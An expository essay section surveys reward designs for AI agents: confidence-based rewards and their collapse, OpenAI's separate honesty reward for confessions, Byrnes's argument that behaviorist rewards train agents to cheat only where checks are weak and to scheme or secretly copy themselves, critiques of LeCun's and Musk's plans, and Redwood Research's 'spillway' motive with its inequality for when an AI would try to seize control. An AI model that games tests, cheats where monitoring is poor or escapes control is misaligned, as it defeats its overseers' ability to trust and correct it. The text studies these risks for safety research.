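Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the external score altogether. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but rewards each answer for the model's confidence in it. They measure confidence as self-certainty, the average distance between the model's forecast p for the next token and a uniform forecast U that treats every token as equally likely:

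self-certainty = average over the answer of KL(U ‖ p)

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when both are equally likely, 0.51 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. It has no upper limit, and the formula does not depend on whether the answer is true.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. As a baseline, they trained the same model with GRPO on a single reward for correct answers:

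| Test | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor, whose only reward is the model's confidence, nearly matched GRPO on maths and did better on code, which neither model had trained on. Dai and colleagues got better maths results by doing nearly the opposite, giving the model a bonus for answers it found improbable. The two findings are compatible because Dai and colleagues kept the reward for correctness and eventually removed the bonus, whereas Intuitor rewards confidence throughout training.

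Some of the gain may also come from learning to write a usable answer. Zhao and colleagues tested a smaller model that scored 0.2% on school maths before training, when it produced mostly repetitive text, and 71.1% afterwards. A model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from its own confidence, so it must have had much of that ability already.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that self-certainty and several similar rewards all measure how concentrated the model's predictions are. Such a reward can strengthen the model's existing tendencies but can't correct them. For example, a related method rewards each answer for matching the model's most common one. If the model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, training will push it towards A every time. Accuracy on that question then rises from 60% to 100% if A is correct, and falls from 40% to zero if B is correct.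 If the most common answer is right on seven out of ten such questions, average accuracy rises from 54% to a maximum of 70%.

That calculation predicts that improvement will stop, but in practice accuracy can also collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes how models that supply their own rewards succeed early and collapse later. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether a reward like Intuitor's can lead to lasting improvement in reasoning. A model rewarded for certainty resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker with its blank screen. The model writes the text that it has to predict, so it can become more certain by writing more predictable text.

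The collapse probably arises because all the questions share one network. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions and leans slightly towards yes. Each reward for a confident yes then strengthens that tendency on the other questions too, until the model answers yes to everything. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this spread and reports that collapse was worse with more training problems and with models that were less certain at the start. In a simplified model, removing the component that the questions shared prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a full network, however, correcting the imbalance between answers only moved the instability elsewhere, and accuracy still fell.

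The finding about the number of problems agrees with *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which reports that small datasets prevent collapse. Confidence is therefore a more plausible reward for briefly practicing a few problems than for a long training run.

A model's confidence can also stop being a good guide to correctness, even while the model trains on correctness itself. Dai and colleagues found that during plain GRPO training, the model was at first more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. It remained when they used the curiosity bonus. So a confidence signal that works well early in training may not work later.

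*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* proposes a successor to Intuitor that ranks the tokens within each answer by certainty, compares the answers with one another at several ranks, and turns the comparisons into a yes-or-no reward, instead of simply rewarding more certainty. It applies this reward selectively. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. But the reward still comes entirely from the model's own predictions, so the model could still be rewarded for a mistake it makes confidently and consistently.

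### A separate reward for honesty

Rewards can also differ in purpose. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes a model that answers a request and then, when asked, writes a confession reporting whether the answer followed instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer.

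For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might cheat by making the program recognise the tests and print the expected results. Suppose the grader doesn't notice and the answer earns 1, while an honest confession earns 1 and a false denial earns 0. If confessing cancelled the reward for the answer, the model would earn 0 + 1 = 1 by admitting the cheating and 1 + 0 = 1 by denying it, so it would have no reason to be honest. When the rewards are separate, admitting it earns 1 + 1 = 2 and denying it still earns 1.

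The honesty reward makes cheating easier for people to discover but does not discourage it, because the answer still earns its 1. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and found that when the model's answer was deceptive or hid a failure, the model often admitted it in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest. Comparing the model before and after training can't show how much of this improvement came from keeping the rewards separate. Measuring that would require a second model trained on a combined reward.

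Both rewards are external, so neither is a cognitive reward, even though a good confession depends on what the model can report about its own behaviour. The rewards have separate sources and apply to separate pieces of writing, much as MAGELLAN's signals apply to separate decisions. But the same network writes both pieces, so what it learns from the reward for one could affect the other piece. The method depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession. If inventing a convincing excuse were easier than admitting a fault, the honesty reward would train the model to make excuses.

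## Proposals for agents with more than one drive

OpenAI's honesty reward applies to one kind of output. Some researchers want to settle the larger question of what set of drives an agent should have and how they should combine. In December 2025, Steven Byrnes called for a field of reward function design to study it. His introduction, *Reward Function Design*, offers human social instincts as evidence that a good answer may exist, since the brain's rewards lead many people to care about others instead of ruthlessly seeking power.

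### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. According to *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with almost no knowledge, like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its rules come from the genes, change little during life, and determine what counts as a reward. Byrnes expects the builders of a brain-like artificial agent to write the steering subsystem by hand and let the rest learn.

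An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains why evolution would need many such rewards. If survival and reproduction were the only rewards, by the time an animal could learn from them it would be dead or would have failed to mate. Evolution therefore added rewards for things that help an animal survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. If this is right, the brain may have a long list of innate rewards, some sensory and some cognitive, rather than a separate system for each kind.

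Fixed rules can't refer directly to anything an animal has to learn about. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels ashamed, although her genes contain no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect the two subsystems. Each receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem. For example, a baby laughs by instinct when it detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles it. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before the laughter. Years later, a joke about an awkward dinner produces a similar pattern, and the assessor predicts laughter. The steering subsystem then responds, although it has no concept of a dinner.

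The evidence supports the general picture better than the details. In mice, an unusually large share of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to its tutor's song or further from it, which is a cognitive reward by Berlyne's test. When the bird sings to a mate, and another goal matters more, the same circuits suppress these error signals. But none of these findings identifies a Thought Assessor, and the essay acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from validated.

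### Rewards for what an agent thinks

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A game score is behaviorist, and so is the grade a program gives a language model's answer. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking, and Byrnes gives curiosity as an example. A curiosity reward based on information gain, for instance, depends on what the agent already believes. Bonuses based on how often the agent has visited a state are borderline, because an observer could calculate them by recording the visits.

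In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying and stealing is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent earns 1 for honest work, 2 for cheating that nobody notices, and −10 for cheating that a checker catches. Half of its tasks have good checks, which catch 90% of cheating, and the other half have poor checks, which catch 5%:

| Behaviour | Average reward, good checks | Average reward, poor checks | Overall average |
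|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cheats | −8.8 | 1.4 | −3.7 |
| Cheats only where checks are poor | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Training therefore favours an agent that cheats selectively. A harsher penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of −10, cheating raises the agent's expected reward wherever checkers catch less than about 8% of it, and with a penalty of −100 it still does so wherever they catch less than about 1%.

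Byrnes fears that a capable agent would take this lesson much further, for instance by secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy could gather money and computing power to help the original get what it wanted. He calls this scheming, by which he means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

Developers could set traps that look like chances to break the rules, and punish the agent whenever it breaks them. Byrnes answers with the example of a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him from wanting to get out. However, he wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas an agent's desires may come largely from the same training that punishes it.

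Developers already train language models on behaviorist rewards, and Byrnes accepts that training on human ratings hasn't produced models that want to launch coups. He attributes this partly to the weakness of that kind of reinforcement learning, since most of a language model's ability comes from its earlier training on text. He adds that models trained on checkable answers have often lied and cheated. His prediction is about future agents that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. He grants that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

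Compassion is the non-behaviorist reward that interests Byrnes most. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, without anyone ever finding out. He would refuse to press it because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, whereas an agent with a purely behaviorist reward would lose nothing by pressing it.

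He suggests that this might work in the brain through a detector for other people, which learns from faces, voices and touch. When nobody is present, the detector still responds to thoughts about people, but it stops learning. Someone who gains by betraying an absent friend therefore wouldn't gradually learn that absent friends don't matter. A programmer could try to imitate this by letting part of an agent's reward system learn only under chosen conditions.

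One way to build a non-behaviorist reward is to monitor the agent's internal activity and include the readings in the reward. But the agent would then gain by having thoughts that the monitor misreads, much as an agent rewarded only for its behavior can gain by misbehaving without getting caught. Byrnes concedes in *The technical alignment problem*, another chapter of his introduction, that many such plans would fail. He also says that curiosity, although it is a non-behaviorist reward, makes an agent less safe, because an agent satisfying its own curiosity isn't doing quite what its designers wanted.

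Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes human social and moral drives as a possible starting point. But he admits that he can't say how strong each drive should be without data, and that people with a drive at either extreme often have serious psychological problems. Test results might also not carry over to the real world, since an agent could feel compassion for other AI systems but none for people. The proposal is an untested research programme rather than a finished design.

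### LeCun's fixed costs and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, described a more complete design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. An intrinsic cost, which learning never changes, measures the agent's present discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts its future discomfort. In simplified form, the cost of a state s is

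C(s) = u₁I₁(s) + u₂I₂(s) + … + T(s)

Each I is the cost from one built-in drive, each u is that drive's weight, and T(s) is the critic's prediction. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. A module called the configurator adjusts the weights to suit the task.

A programmer can build in curiosity as a drive by making the cost fall when the agent meets a new situation, as it might when the battery is full or people nearby seem happy. By raising the weight on curiosity, the configurator could send a robot to an unexplored room instead of its charger, much as a higher β sends Agent57 into the corridor. Curiosity and the need to charge have separate sources, but the agent compares plans by their total cost.

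LeCun has claimed that this architecture would make AI controllable and steerable. Byrnes (2023) disagrees in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A fixed drive can't drift during training, but a programmer has to define it correctly. If the code recognises happy people by their smiles, the agent can lower its cost by forcing people to smile, and later learning won't correct the definition. Byrnes compares such mistakes to the story of a Soviet shoe factory whose bonus depended on the number of shoes it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes.

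LeCun has also suggested making AI submissive to people. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects that his proposal has too few specifics to criticise in detail.

Researchers at Meta have since built systems that resemble LeCun's world model. One of them, V-JEPA 2 (2025), learned from video and a small amount of robot data, then planned simple movements for a robot arm by choosing actions whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. The researchers supplied that goal, so it did not come from built-in drives. The experiment is evidence that an agent can plan with a learned world model, but LeCun's combination of needs, empathy and curiosity is still untested.

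### Curiosity as the only drive

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed an AI with a single overriding cognitive motive. He argued that a maximally curious AI would preserve people because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He also thought this was better than programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. In an interview in late 2025, Musk named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for AI. This makes the plan a mixture of motives, but the list doesn't specify weights for them.

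Scott Alexander replied to the original version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might keep half of humanity happy and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and then move on, much as scientists returned to harsher experiments after building colonies of contented rats. Simulating people could also take fewer resources than keeping them alive.

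Musk's claim holds only if people stay more interesting than anything the agent could make with the same resources. None of the usual measures of curiosity guarantees that, because a curious agent might prefer random noise, run out of things to learn about people, or replace them with something newer.

Alexander also doubts that developers could train the right kind of curiosity. Suppose they reward an AI for exploring ruined cities in Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. It might learn to value discovery, or it might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Either goal would make it explore those places, but an AI with the second goal might eventually empty the solar system so that there was nothing left to learn about. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since people could ask it to be curious and tell it to stop.

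The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a similar objection to a superintelligence that values truth above all else. Happy, free people aren't an efficient means of discovering truths, so such an AI would have reason to use their resources for something else. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, distinguishes wanting truth for its own sake from wanting it as a means to other goals. An AI that wanted truth only as a means might want to know everything about people and still not care what happens to them.

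Yudkowsky values curiosity more highly as part of a mixture of drives. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities that matter most to the future, because people who get bored keep looking for new things to learn. But he doesn't expect an AI to share this trait just because exploring is useful. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips an hour, and an hour of research has a 20% chance of raising its output to 11. The machine gives up 10 paperclips to do the research and gains an average of 0.2 for each hour that follows, so the research is worthwhile only if more than 50 hours remain. Otherwise, the machine repeats the best method it knows. A person would get bored, because people want some novelty for its own sake.

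Designers would also have to define novelty so that it excludes trivial changes, such as a different colour in a video game. Yudkowsky thinks an agent should not get bored with basic processes such as breathing, or with general ones such as changing its beliefs in response to evidence. He thinks it should seek novelty in activities between these two levels. One commenter objected that some people happily play the same racing game thousands of times, so people may disagree about how much novelty is enough.

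### A drive that developers can satisfy

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes adding a drive to absorb the effects of faulty training rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Training then strengthens whatever motive led the model to do this. For example, if a model made its program exit early to pass a programming test, and did so out of a desire for power, the reward would strengthen that desire.

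Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) suggests giving a model a less dangerous motive for reward hacking before the training in which it might learn to cheat. This motive, a desire to score well on the current task, is named after the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam. Developers would instill it by training the model on documents and examples that describe it. If the model later cheats, training should strengthen this desire instead of something worse. After training, developers would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does.

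Suppose a model gives a value of 1 to a genuine attempt and 0 to a cheat, then adds 3 for full marks. It faces a task that it can't solve honestly:

| | Genuine attempt that fails | Cheat that passes |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| With full marks guaranteed | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

The model cheats during training but makes a genuine attempt once a full score is guaranteed. Its desire for score is as strong as before, but that desire now adds the same amount to cheating and to a genuine attempt, so it no longer affects the choice. Thirst works differently, because water loses its value to an agent with a homeostatic reward only after the agent drinks.

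Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such drives to hunger. Wanting food is compatible with being a good person, but many people would lie or steal if they could get food no other way. The post proposes finding out what an AI wants and giving it almost all of this, provided that it is cheap and nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. In theory, an AI with only such desires would not try to seize control as long as

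chance of success < share of its desires satisfied × chance that developers keep their promise

If developers satisfy 99% of an agent's desires and the agent fully trusts them, it would need at least a 99% chance of success. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their promise, a 49.5% chance is enough.

Satisfying one desire may give a worse one more influence. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose unintended motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones determine most of its misbehaviour, though the AI still has a reason to avoid getting caught. A perfect score would also not satisfy an AI that wanted to influence which version of itself developers deploy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that motives like this are plausible and carry different risks from a desire for reward on the current task.

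The spillway could also fail during training. If the model learns to exit early out of habit, a promise of full marks won't stop it. The desire for score might also replace the model's helpful motives, since that desire alone is enough to earn every reward. Once full marks were guaranteed, the model would then have little reason to be useful. Even a model with good intentions might give up after repeated failures if it had relied on the desire for score to keep going. Developers might also cause more cheating by making that desire acceptable.

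Redwood Research suggests combining the spillway with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. It cites research in which models trained this way still cheated afterwards. But it also worries that the spillway might weaken the prompt's effect.

The spillway remains untested in its published form. Redwood Research said experiments were under way but reported no results. An informal trial of the related proposal used only two conversations, in which Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences. A better test would put two copies of a model through the same faulty training but give only one the spillway. Researchers could then set both copies impossible programming tasks, with and without a guarantee of full marks. If the spillway works, the guarantee should reduce cheating much more in the copy that has it, without making that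 copy give up sooner on tasks it could solve.

### Weights, satisfaction and conflict

The proposals differ in who controls the drives and how an agent would choose between them:

| Proposal | Who sets the weights | Can a drive be satisfied? | What happens in a conflict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's reward function design | Programmers, partly by trial and error | Some can, such as hunger | The agent favours the plan it values most overall | Indirect evidence from brains; untested in an agent |
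| LeCun's architecture | Programmers write the drives and the configurator adjusts their weights | Hunger can; curiosity can return with each new situation | The agent picks the plan with the lowest total cost | Tests of planning with a world model; the drives are untested |
| Musk's original curiosity plan | Nobody, because there is only one drive | Perhaps, if nothing is left to learn | Curiosity always wins | Untested |
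| Redwood Research's spillway | Training sets the strength of the desire for score | Yes, through a guarantee of full marks | The desire for score may win during training; other motives should decide afterwards | No published results; untested |

The proposals differ in how a robot nurse would decide whether to withhold a patient's medicine to learn more about a disease. Musk's maximally curious AI would withhold it whenever the knowledge was interesting enough. In LeCun's design, the decision would depend on how heavily the robot weighs harm against information. If the information adds 3 points and the harm subtracts 2, a robot that weighs them equally withholds the medicine. It gives the medicine only if it weighs harm more than one and a half times as heavily as information. Byrnes hopes compassion would make even the thought of withholding the medicine unpleasant, whether or not anyone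 was watching, but compassion would still have to outweigh curiosity.

A spillway would help only if the nurse were withholding the medicine to raise a score. It wouldn't satisfy curiosity about the disease, because the nurse couldn't learn from full marks what would happen to the patient without the medicine. Redwood Research's method relies on developers being able to satisfy the model's drive without changing anything else, which is much easier to do with a score than with knowledge.
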